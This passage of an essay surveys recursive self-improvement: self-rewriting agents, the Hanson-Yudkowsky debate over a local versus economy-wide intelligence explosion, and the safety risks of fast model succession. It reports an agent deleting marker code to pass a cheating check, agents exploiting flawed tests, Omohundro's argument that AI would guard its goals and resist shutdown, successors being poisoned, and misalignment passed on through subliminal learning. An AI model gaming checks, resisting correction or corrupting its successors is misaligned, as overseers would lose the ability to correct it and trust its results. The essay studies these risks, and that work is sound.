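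The second test used stronger agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks and keeps a rewrite only if it scores better on hidden data. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Engineers at the company Weco AI had spent two years developing an agent that scored 0.749. The final AIDE² agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which had played no part in the run.

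That result is impressive for automated engineering, but the human-built agent made all the rewrites in that run, so one program was improving another. Srikanth and colleagues therefore added what they call an *ignition test*. They took an improved agent from halfway through the run and made it the rewriter in three new 50-step runs, then compared it with the human-built rewriter in three runs from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each were too few to show a real difference, and more would have cost too much.

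### Where the gains level off

All the self-rewriting agents described here since the Darwin Gödel Machine keep their language models fixed. A better scaffold helps a model use the abilities it already has, and Ord expects such changes to run out soon. The SWE-bench Pro comparison fits that view. ELITE and the two Gödel machines searched in quite different ways, yet their final scores were within about two tasks of one another. They may have reached the limits of the same model, or of a test with only 60 tasks.

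A newer model can matter more than a long search. The model that Liu and colleagues used solved 50.8% of Polyglot before any self-modification, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, with an older model, reached 30.7% after its search. The gap is large, though the test conditions may have differed.

A program could in principle also train its own model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe this possibility but left it out because of the cost. Training the model would bring back the long training runs that slow the loop at AI companies. It also risks *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. Developers can reduce that risk by training only on attempts that pass a reliable check, but someone has to supply the check.

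The same need limits programs that edit only their scaffolds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that every method depends on a reliable signal of what counts as an improvement. People wrote the benchmarks for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and a program that scores near 100% has little left to learn from them. ELITE doesn't use benchmark scores during its search, but people still wrote its basic checks, and its performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the checks that filter out broken programs.

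Gains on one test may also fail to carry over to another. The Darwin Gödel Machine's record is mixed:

| What changed after the search | Starting agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| From SWE-bench to Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| From Polyglot to SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| On SWE-bench, to the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| On Polyglot, to the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

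The improvements found on SWE-bench were broadly useful, while those found on Polyglot greatly helped the model used in the search but barely helped a different one. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), which measures how agents learn from experience, likewise finds that gains often transfer only partly to unfamiliar environments. It also finds that some agents get worse with practice.

The last problem is cheating, which had already occurred in EURISKO. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from pretending to use tools. Their scoring program looked for markers that showed when an agent had used a tool, and checked whether the model was merely writing the markers itself. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by deleting the code that produced the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The best solution that didn't cheat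 scored 1.67 out of 2. The scoring code was hidden from the agents, and cheating was more common when they could see it.

Self-improvement can reduce cheating. On tasks outside its selection tests, AIDE² lowered the rate at which agents exploited a flawed measure from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. Its final agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. But an agent that can repair its own test can also weaken it, and 32% is still high for a program meant to run unattended.

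### Does a program need a model of itself?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think these systems level off for a deeper reason. They start from John von Neumann, who in the 1940s studied machines that build other machines. He argued that below some level of complexity, a machine can build only simpler ones, while above it a machine can build others at least as complex as itself. His self-reproducing machine needed both a working mechanism and a description of that mechanism that it could copy.

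They propose a similar *introspection threshold* for self-improvement. They argue that a program can improve itself without outside help only if it can obtain an adequate description of its own workings, simulate how it would behave, and use the result to choose a change. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that programs with access to their own source code are possible. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang extend the idea to a program that runs a copy of itself inside a simulated computer, and prove that, under their definitions, it is equivalent to a Gödel machine.

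By this standard, today's language models have only "quasi-introspection". They can comment on their own answers and sometimes predict their mistakes, but the evidence doesn't show that they can inspect or change everything that produces their behaviour. The agents above can read every line of their scaffolds, but most of their ability comes from a neural network that they can't read in the same way.

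The mathematics shows that such a program can exist, but not that improvement must stall without one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that they can't measure the threshold, and that their verdict on current models is a judgement about design rather than a consequence of Kleene's theorem. There is also good reason to doubt that the threshold is necessary, because human engineers have improved AI for decades without a complete description of their own brains or of the networks they train. They make a change, test it and keep what works, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine. A better self-model would probably make the search more efficient by ruling out bad changes early, but that is a weaker claim than saying improvement must stall below the threshold.

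### What would count as evidence

A rising benchmark score can't show that a program has sustained its own improvement, because an editor that never changes can produce one too. The ignition test is a better starting point. Researchers could have the original program and several later versions each improve a copy of the same simple agent, with the same model, budget and unseen tasks. If the original raised the agent's score by 5 points and three successive versions raised it by 6, 7 and 8, the program would be getting better at improving agents. If all four raised it by 5, the program's rising benchmark score would reflect only better performance on tasks.

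The program would also have to keep improving its own latest version, and get better at doing so fast enough to keep up as the remaining changes got harder. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The first two came within six steps and the other five took about 16 steps each on average. That shows no sign of acceleration, although a single run with a fixed rewriter isn't enough to rule it out.

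A convincing demonstration would need many such runs over many generations. The researchers would have to avoid giving the program a stronger model, writing new tests when it had exhausted the old ones, or choosing the winners themselves. They would also need to test it in fields it had not practised, using tests it could not see or edit. By late 2026, none of these projects had met all these conditions.

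## One system, one company or a whole industry

The self-rewriting programs built so far have all relied on outside help, such as a trained model and a benchmark. A larger system would contain more of what it needs, so it might keep improving where a single program stalls. If one program were enough to set off an intelligence explosion, a small team could do it in secret, but if it took the whole economy, everyone would see it coming and no single developer could start or stop it.

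### Four candidates

Most proposals fit one of four starting points:

| Starting point | Inputs it contains | Inputs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| One program | Its own code, tools and stored notes | A trained model, chips, tests, new data |
| One model run as many copies | The model's abilities and the combined work of the copies | Chips, tests, problems to work on, training runs for a successor |
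| One company | Staff, models, private methods and data, the chips it controls | More chips and electricity, money, new staff, expert data, published research |
| The whole economy | Every developer, plus universities, chip factories, power stations and customers | Only raw materials and energy |

A program is part of a company, and the company is part of the economy, so the same progress can be self-sustaining for one and not for another. A program that edits only its scaffold depends on the company to train a better model, and the company depends on the rest of the economy for more chips. Larger systems make more of what they need, so they are more likely to sustain an acceleration, but they also have to wait for slower steps such as building factories.

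There is no sharp line between one program and many copies. I. J. Good thought that whether closely linked machines were one machine or several was a matter of definition, and Yudkowsky uses "agency" to cover any well-coordinated group. His argument is about whether one such group could get far ahead of everyone else.

### A threshold that one project crosses first

Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of a local start, and the economist Robin Hanson is its best-known critic. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued about it in late 2008. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities.) Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single AI written by programmers would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

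Yudkowsky's case begins with Fermi's reactor, where the neutron count kept levelling off until *k*, the number of new neutrons per neutron, passed 1. The count then took two minutes to double, because the reactor needed the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that appeared after a delay to keep *k* above 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had pushed *k* past 1 by the same narrow margin, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

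If AI research has a similar threshold, the first project to cross it could leave behind rivals that were only slightly less advanced. In Yudkowsky's most local scenario, a competitor is seven days behind, but the leading AI improves so quickly that those seven days become a large technological lead, and it can shut its competitors down.

But the reactor also illustrates the opposite view. Adding uranium raised *k* because fewer neutrons escaped from the larger pile before hitting anything, and ideas similarly escape from companies. Suppose that each improvement leads to 1.2 further improvements across the industry, and that half of them come from people at other companies. In a company cut off from the rest, each improvement would lead to only 0.6 more, so its gains would level off at a total of 2.5 improvements for every original one, including the original. The industry's improvements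 would instead grow by 20% a round. A company could have an intelligence explosion on its own only if each improvement led to more than one further improvement inside the company.

### Human evolution and cheap copies

Yudkowsky thought a single AI could set off an intelligence explosion because it could change how its own mind works. People have improved their tools and methods for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed much the same. Some discoveries, such as calculus, also make many kinds of problems easier, so an AI that made a similar discovery about intelligence might improve at many tasks at once.

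Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and evolution did not take ten times as long to produce each further step, yet humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. Humans also kept their lead, because their genetic improvements did not spread to chimpanzees. Knowledge does spread between countries. Yudkowsky notes that China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. On this account, a lead lasts only if something stops the improvements from spreading.

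Software also has the advantage that a developer can copy a trained model with everything it knows, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. Human groups combine their abilities badly, too. Yudkowsky's example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, who coordinated through an online forum under four chess masters.

Hanson read the evolutionary record differently. In a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he argues that humans outcompeted other primates mainly by sharing culture. Once a species can pass on what it learns, knowledge can build up quickly even if its brains are only modestly better. If Hanson is right, the precedent favours groups that share, and a secretive project would give up what made humans successful. We can't tell from the record which account is right, since larger brains and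 richer culture developed together. The species barrier was also unusually effective at keeping knowledge from spreading, whereas AI researchers change jobs, publish papers and study one another's products.

### Thousands of small insights

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. He asked, as an investor might, what evidence would make anyone believe the plan could work.

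The closest real case was discouraging. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

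Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was much weaker than the one he had in mind. A computer mouse doesn't change its user's brain, whereas an AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories could adopt it and use it on the next problem. This difference is real, but the AI systems of 2026 fall between these two cases. Coding agents do part of the thinking, while people still lead most of the research.

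Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed what determines how far the best competitor pulls ahead. A lead tends to grow if past wins make the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need inputs from one another. Hanson observed that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, while the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

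Robin Hanson also expected fast growth. He thought that if earlier jumps in the growth rate were a guide, the economy might one day double every week to every month, though he gave the pattern a 25 to 50% chance of failing. He disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether that growth would come from a single system or the wider economy. Yudkowsky also objected to the extrapolation, because every one of those trends since humans arrived came from human brains working at the same speed.

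In the 2016 passage, Hanson wrote that a local explosion would require one small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, to find a powerful set of innovations and keep it secret. Its AI would then have to outdo the rest of the world combined at innovation or theft, all within days to months. He compared this to a comic-book plot about a super-villain. He gave fifteen reasons for doubt, including that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in sixty years and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware.

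The first of those reasons has not held up well. Two innovations accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains in the decade that Gundlach and colleagues studied, a concentration that Yudkowsky would have predicted. But both helped most at large scale, so they depended on hardware. Their inventors also published them, so every developer could use them. Companies are more secretive now, so the next such discovery may not spread as fast.

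### Can AI systems share what they learn?

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that improvements would stay with the system that made them. Two AIs with different designs that had both seen an apple would store the idea in effectively different languages. Developers sometimes shared training examples, but they did not buy ready-made knowledge to plug into a new program. Hanson answered that new technologies start out in many varieties and then settle on standards. He also thought an AI would have to inherit a great deal of human knowledge, and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

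Hanson was mostly right about sharing. The leading developers settled on variants of the transformer, so a method that works for one often works for the others. Anyone can download a trained model and build on it, which is very close to the trade in ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. Models also gain human knowledge from text that people wrote, as Hanson expected. But they gain it when developers train a fairly simple design on enormous amounts of data, which looks a lot like the approach he dismissed. He had more sympathy for Cyc, Lenat's hand-written collection of common sense.

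By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer considered a shared explosion completely unthinkable. Open-source chess programs had made faster progress because their developers shared algorithms. He still leaned towards a local explosion, mainly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be so large that little else would matter.

He added that an explosion could be global among machines and still exclude people, because AI systems might trade improvements freely with one another, but nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

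### Chollet's self-improving civilisation

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, went further than Hanson. His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argued that it is civilisation that improves itself. A person's abilities depend on language, books, tools and other people, and a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have had few of these. So a superhuman brain could not design a greater one by itself, any more than one person could. Chollet wrote that civilisation has long been improving itself, and that progress has been roughly linear because whenever one part speeds up, another becomes a bottleneck.

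Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. His best example was the board game Go. Generations of players had built up knowledge that no individual could have reinvented. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it in three days by playing against itself.

AlphaGo Zero shows that one system can surpass all that people have learned about a particular field. But Go is unusually favourable because its rules are fixed and every game has a clear winner, so AlphaGo Zero could produce all its own data. An AI researcher has to wait for experiments on scarce chips, and may not know for months whether a method works at full size.

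Chollet also appealed to a theorem that no problem-solving method can beat chance across all possible problems, so that intelligence must always be specialised. Yudkowsky answered with a coin that might be biased. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next flip will be heads, after *M* heads and *N* tails, as:

chance of heads = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After four heads in a row, Laplace's rule still gives tails a one in six chance. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about 67%. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance does better if the coin has that bias, but the estimates from Laplace's rule soon get close to almost any bias. The theorem averages over every conceivable world, including those without patterns. In a world with patterns, some methods work far more widely than others, so the theorem doesn't rule out a system that is better than people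 at most things.

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast, because they would have to make do with smaller experiments. Bottlenecks would then waste 95% of the extra speed, but the researchers would still make 50 years of progress in a year. No data supports the figure of 50, but it illustrates how a severe bottleneck can still leave room for an intelligence explosion.

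Chollet's argument applies less strongly to present AI than to a brain in isolation, because a model trained on much of the internet has already absorbed a large share of what civilisation has written down. His argument still holds for physical infrastructure, since the model has no chip factories or power stations of its own.

### Drexler's many services

The engineer Eric Drexler thought an intelligence explosion was possible without a machine that improves itself. In a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he called automating research and development the most direct path to an explosion, and saw no natural role in it for agents that transform themselves. His 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes developers using each advance in learning methods to widen the range of AI services. One of those services is developing new services, so AI technology as a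 whole improves at the speed of AI. A later update, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, notes that language models already generate data for training other language models.

Yudkowsky had raised the main objection ten years earlier. He doubted that anyone could build an AI with human ability in biology research and nothing else, because research draws on so many other abilities. He compared this to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

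As Drexler described, models now help people train new models, and no leading model rewrites itself. Yudkowsky was right about generality, since the same model can write code, read papers and plan experiments, depending on its instructions. Drexler's many services may therefore turn out to be many copies of one model inside one company. His account explains how the loop could work without a self-modifying machine, but it leaves open how widely the work would spread.

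### How far ahead the leaders are

As far as anyone has documented, AI does the most research inside a few companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models and keep stronger ones for internal use. A company can also pull ahead quickly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's score on its own capability index rose by about eight points between Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. A gain of that size used to take the company about six months.

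METR's figures are also slight evidence of a local acceleration, because the speed-up was larger for Anthropic's models (1.9-fold) than for all developers' models pooled (1.4-fold). But Anthropic may have been repeating a speed-up that OpenAI went through a year earlier, which would be evidence that methods spread.

The meaning of a lead depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose that two companies progress at the old pace, one of them three months ahead, and the leader then speeds up. The rival might stay at the old pace, or it might make the same speed-up three months later, when it reaches the point where the leader made it. The lead, in months of progress at the old pace, would be:

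| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader at 2×, rival unchanged | Leader at 2×, rival follows | Leader at 10×, rival unchanged | Leader at 10×, rival follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 57 | 30 |
| 12 | 15 | 6 | 111 | 30 |

A rival that speeds up too is never more than three months behind on the calendar. At twice the old pace, those three months equal half a year of old-pace progress, which is a commercial advantage. At ten times the old pace, they equal two and a half years, and the two companies would have very different technology. If the rival never speeds up, then after one year at ten times the old pace the leader is ahead by more than nine years of old-pace progress.

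Yudkowsky's seven-day lead requires much faster growth. At ten times the old pace, seven days bring as much progress as 70 days did before. To fit a decade of progress at the old pace into seven days, the leader would have to move more than 500 times as fast.

The same arithmetic gives a rough test of whether improvements are spreading. Anthropic's faster pace began around October 2025. If the developers of downloadable models had started level with it and stayed at the old pace, they would have made 14 months of progress by December 2026. At twice that pace, Anthropic would have made the same progress in seven months, so the other developers would now be seven months behind. A lag of only about three months would suggest that they had sped up as well. The test would cover only public models, though, so a company that holds back its best systems could be much further ahead than it looks.

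Outside inputs also limit how far one company can advance alone. AI companies buy chips from suppliers that also sell to their rivals, and even Google, which designs its own, depends on other firms to manufacture them. Much of the data for post-training comes from experts on short contracts, who can work for a competitor next. This interdependence, which is on Hanson's list, spreads the gains. Revenue concentrates them, because the company with the best model can earn more and outbid the others for chips.

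### Whose self is improving?

With work spread over so many people and machines, it is hard to say what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. Salvaggio (2026) raised this question in November in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He argues that every improvement loop needs a signal to stand in for human judgement, and that something has to produce that signal and change it when necessary. A test can show whether an agent's code runs faster, but not whether faster code was worth pursuing.

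His second worry is about the many-copies candidate. Agents that run on the same trained model tend to converge on the same ideas, so a thousand copies may add much less variety than a thousand people. Salvaggio cites *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), a study in which agents attempted research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering but failed to recognise when an approach had gone wrong and they should start again. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected the results.

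That study covered only two questions. In TasteVal, the best model designed experiments more efficiently than human experts. The results may differ because TasteVal supplied well-chosen problems. If so, people still contribute by choosing problems and deciding to abandon bad ideas, and more copies of the same model would not replace them.

One way to identify what is improving itself is to imagine removing parts of the system. Anthropic's researchers would probably return to roughly their old pace without Claude, and if the researchers left, nobody would lead the roughly three-quarters of the work that Claude did not lead in August. Without the automatic tests, neither would have a quick way to tell good changes from bad. So for now the self-improving system is the whole company, including its staff, agents and test systems. That system could shrink as AI takes over more of the work, until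 the staff no longer make much difference to the pace.

It is harder to decide whether chip production counts as part of the self-improving system. Anthropic could keep improving its models for some time without new chips, but whether it could keep accelerating is the unsolved question about software explosions. If a company accelerates only while its supply of chips grows, the self-improving system includes its suppliers.

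### Which starting points look likely

An intelligence explosion is least likely to start with a lone program in a small laboratory. The threshold would have to be low enough for a modest system to cross, which Yudkowsky once thought possible. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, so he reasoned that an AI need not match a good computer scientist to begin improving itself. In 2013 his best guess was that the threshold lay somewhere between a better optimising compiler and a machine equal to John von Neumann that could think faster and work on many things at once. Present AI systems are well inside that range, at least for AI research. They write most of Anthropic's code, and they run quickly and in great numbers. So far they have roughly doubled the pace at one company, which counts against the lower part of his range.

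Many copies of one model could provide enough research labour, but they would also need chips, tests and training runs, which a leading AI company already has. An intelligence explosion would therefore most likely start inside such a company, with people still involved at first. This falls between the two positions in the 2008 debate. Progress would be far more concentrated than the economy-wide growth Hanson expected, but the company would have thousands of staff and a large share of the world's AI chips, unlike the tiny team he ridiculed.

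If AI progress began to accelerate inside one company, that company would not necessarily end up in sole control. At the speeds seen so far, rivals a few months behind could probably keep up. They might fall behind if progress sped up far more than tenfold, if the crucial method stayed secret, or if the leader used its advantage to hold them back. An acceleration that needed new factories would involve the whole economy, so it is the most likely to produce years of growth and the least likely to produce a sudden jump.

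Tracking the lag between developers would help to tell these cases apart. If the leader sped up but the lag stayed at three months, improvements would still be spreading. A lag that grew to six months and then nine would suggest that one company had begun to pull away.

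## Why a fast succession of designers makes safety harder

Good said the machine would be the "last invention" people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Researchers now work on a similar problem called *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment is already hard when people lead most of the research and a new model takes months to build. It gets harder if new models arrive faster and each one helps shape the next.

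### Less time for every check

If five years of progress took six months, developers and governments would have a tenth of the usual time for every test, repair and public decision. Suppose outside experts need three months to examine a new model. In that time, the technology would advance as much as it used to in two and a half years, so their report might describe a model that the developer has already replaced. A law that took two years to pass would come into force after 20 years' worth of progress.

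Ord thinks AI-driven acceleration would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, so AI safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand and respond could all fall behind. He cites Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that the order in which abilities arrive could matter a great deal. When AI is advancing rapidly, a small shift in timing could decide whether a protective technology comes before or after the danger it addresses.

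Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Suppose a dangerous technology is 30 months away without AI, and the defence against it needs 12 months of research followed by 12 months of manufacturing and distribution. The defence is ready six months early. If AI makes all the research ten times as fast but doesn't speed up manufacturing or distribution, the danger arrives after three months and the defence after about 13. People are unprotected for about ten months, and even instant research on the defence would only cut that to nine.

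### Errors passed from one generation to the next

Training can give a model the wrong aims in at least two ways, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Goal misspecification* occurs when the goal people set imperfectly matches what they want. In one experiment, feedback on AI systems' answers made the systems better at convincing people that the answers were right, but did not make the answers correct more often. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

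If a model with such a fault chose the training data for its successor, or graded the successor's answers, the fault could shape the new model too. A model that had learned to sound convincing might reward its successor for doing the same.

Small risks add up over a long line of models. Suppose that each generation keeps the intended aims with a fixed reliability, that failures are independent, and that nobody ever repairs one. The chance that the line is still intact is the reliability raised to the power of the number of generations:

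| Generations | 99% reliable | 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

When generations are shorter, more of them pass between inspections, so a failure is more likely before anyone looks closely. Suppose that people thoroughly inspect the latest model twice a year, and that each generation has a 1% chance of failure, however long it takes. If a generation takes three months, two pass between inspections, and the chance of at least one failure in that time is about 2%. If a generation takes a week, 26 pass, and the chance is about 23%.

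In practice, failures would probably not be independent, because successive models would share training methods and tests. In the extreme case, a method works for every generation or for none. If it had a 99% chance of working, each line would have a 99% chance of staying intact however long it ran, but a bad method would fail in every line that used it. Reliability could also drop as models become more capable and harder to test. If the failure rate started at 0.1% and grew by a tenth with each generation, only about 30% of lines would be intact after 50 generations, compared with 95% at a constant rate.

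Repairs would help a great deal. If 1% of intact lines failed in each generation, and people found and fixed 20% of the broken ones, the share of intact lines would settle at about 95%. This calculation assumes that a faulty model does nothing to stop people from finding its fault. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, and Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the later ones. In that case, one missed failure could be permanent.

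### Would an AI system protect its own goals?

According to an older argument, capable AI systems would try to keep their goals from drifting. In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) reasoned that an agent would judge any change to itself by its current goals. If an agent that values books were altered to value burning them, it would later destroy what it now wants to keep. So it has a strong reason to protect its *utility function*, the measure it uses to rank possible outcomes.

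Omohundro allowed three exceptions, in which an agent might change its own utility function. It might have an unusual goal that refers to the stored function itself, such as making that function read zero. It might delete parts of the function that it never expected to use, if storing them took too many resources. And it might adopt a desire for revenge, even though revenge would harm its other goals, and reveal that desire to rivals so that they would believe its threats.

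If the first powerful designer had the right goals, goal preservation would help, because the designer would have its own reasons to pass them on. A designer with the wrong goals would protect those too, and might resist repair. Omohundro thought that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, because it could not win games while off. He also doubted that people could stop such a system from modifying itself, because it would look for ways around any barrier. It might, for example, build a second agent to do what it could not.

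The argument applies to an agent with definite goals that reasons about its own future. No one has shown that present language models fit that description well. Omohundro accepted that early systems might have goals that were implicit in their algorithms, but expected them to work out those goals and state them explicitly. That may be very hard for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. A model could therefore try to pass on its goals and fail, as its developers can.

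### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

To preserve its goals, a designer needs some way to tell whether its successor will share them. It can't do this by predicting everything the successor will do. A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger opponent would play just as well, and a designer that could predict all its successor's decisions would likewise gain little by building it.

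Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took up this problem in 2013 and proposed what they called the Vingean principle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) restates it as the requirement that a theory of trust allow for a successor whose actions the designer can't predict. Trust has to come from more general reasoning about what kind of system the successor is. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents later work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on the same question.

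Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets their criteria. Such an agent could trust its successor if it could prove that the successor's proofs are sound. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. The agent could trust a successor that reasoned from weaker assumptions, but that successor would need an even weaker one, so each generation would lose some of its power to reason.

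Agents that work with probabilities instead of proofs may avoid this obstacle. Demski and colleagues sketch two results for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. In the first, the agent picks a plan in advance for every situation it might face. If the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks, rewriting itself can't improve on the best plan, so it never has a reason to prefer a change.

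But an agent that plans everything in advance has no unpredictable successor to trust, so the first result doesn't address the original problem. The second result is more realistic because the agent makes each decision separately, but the proof needs an extra assumption that these decisions already fit together well. Demski and colleagues themselves call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

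They also say that such theorems are far from giving significant practical advice. For now, the theory mostly shows how much a designer would have to know about its successor. People face the same problem at the start of the succession, when they have to decide whether to trust a system that is better at AI research than they are.

### Traits that pass through training data

Experiments show that a model can pass on a trait even when nobody intends it to. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

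1. Instruct one model, the teacher, to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

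Student models often gave their teacher's answer. In tests by Nief and colleagues, an open-weight Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, the share rose to as much as 50.4% with the model's default standing instructions, and to 97.9% with instructions that called it ChatGPT. Cloud and colleagues found that students trained on numbers, computer code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher became misaligned too. A company that filters harmful text out of its training data could therefore still pass on a harmful tendency.

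Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. The 50.4% for wolves fell to 12.9% when they tested the same student without the standing instructions used in its training. They had also used LoRA, a common method that takes little compute because it trains only a small add-on to the network. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole network. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding but reports essentially no effect in one family of models, Ministral.

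On the other hand, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after retraining a whole network, although a very small one. They also tested how similar the teacher and student have to be. They counted students that became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any of the control students, which had trained on numbers from a model without the trait:

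| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting settings, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting settings and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

All four shares are well above chance, but the effect is far weaker between different models. In a separate test, Blank and colleagues found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). So a company that keeps retraining copies of one model is probably more exposed to this effect than one that trains each successor from scratch with a new design.

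The more models a trait passes through, the more chances it has to fade. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a trait through ten generations. They trained three copies of a Qwen model to favour owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers that each one produced. They repeated this with the numbers from each new copy. The owl-trained models mentioned owls in every answer to a set of questions about animals. The first generation of copies trained on numbers did so in 55.6% of their answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never did.

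Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. By the tenth generation, this shift was still more than half as large as the teachers' own. Without their usual standing instructions, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the internal shift remained. Anyone who tested only their behaviour in that setting would have thought the trait was gone. The exact rates may not be typical, because the team picked two of the three teachers for how much of their output survived the filter.

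A harmful trait would be more dangerous if it grew with each generation. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' writing, which could display a trait openly. They tried seven traits, including flattery, contempt for people and misalignment, and most faded or stayed about the same. A trait became much stronger in only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents. Growth also tended to make the writing less coherent. One model trained to be superstitiously optimistic ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis. This incoherence would make a growing trait easier to notice.

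Traits did grow reliably in one setting, when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers over the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model for each generation. They suggest that developers limit this kind of continual training. An AI system that kept improving itself without ever starting afresh would be closer to the riskier setting.

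Misalignment can also be reversed. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give harmful responses in a narrow field, such as medicine or finance, then used them to train student models on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned even when they wrote all the training text themselves and the teacher only scored it. But training on good examples from almost any field, or with an aligned teacher, restored the students' good behaviour. Failures in a line of models therefore need not be permanent, as long as people notice them and still have a trustworthy teacher or data set.

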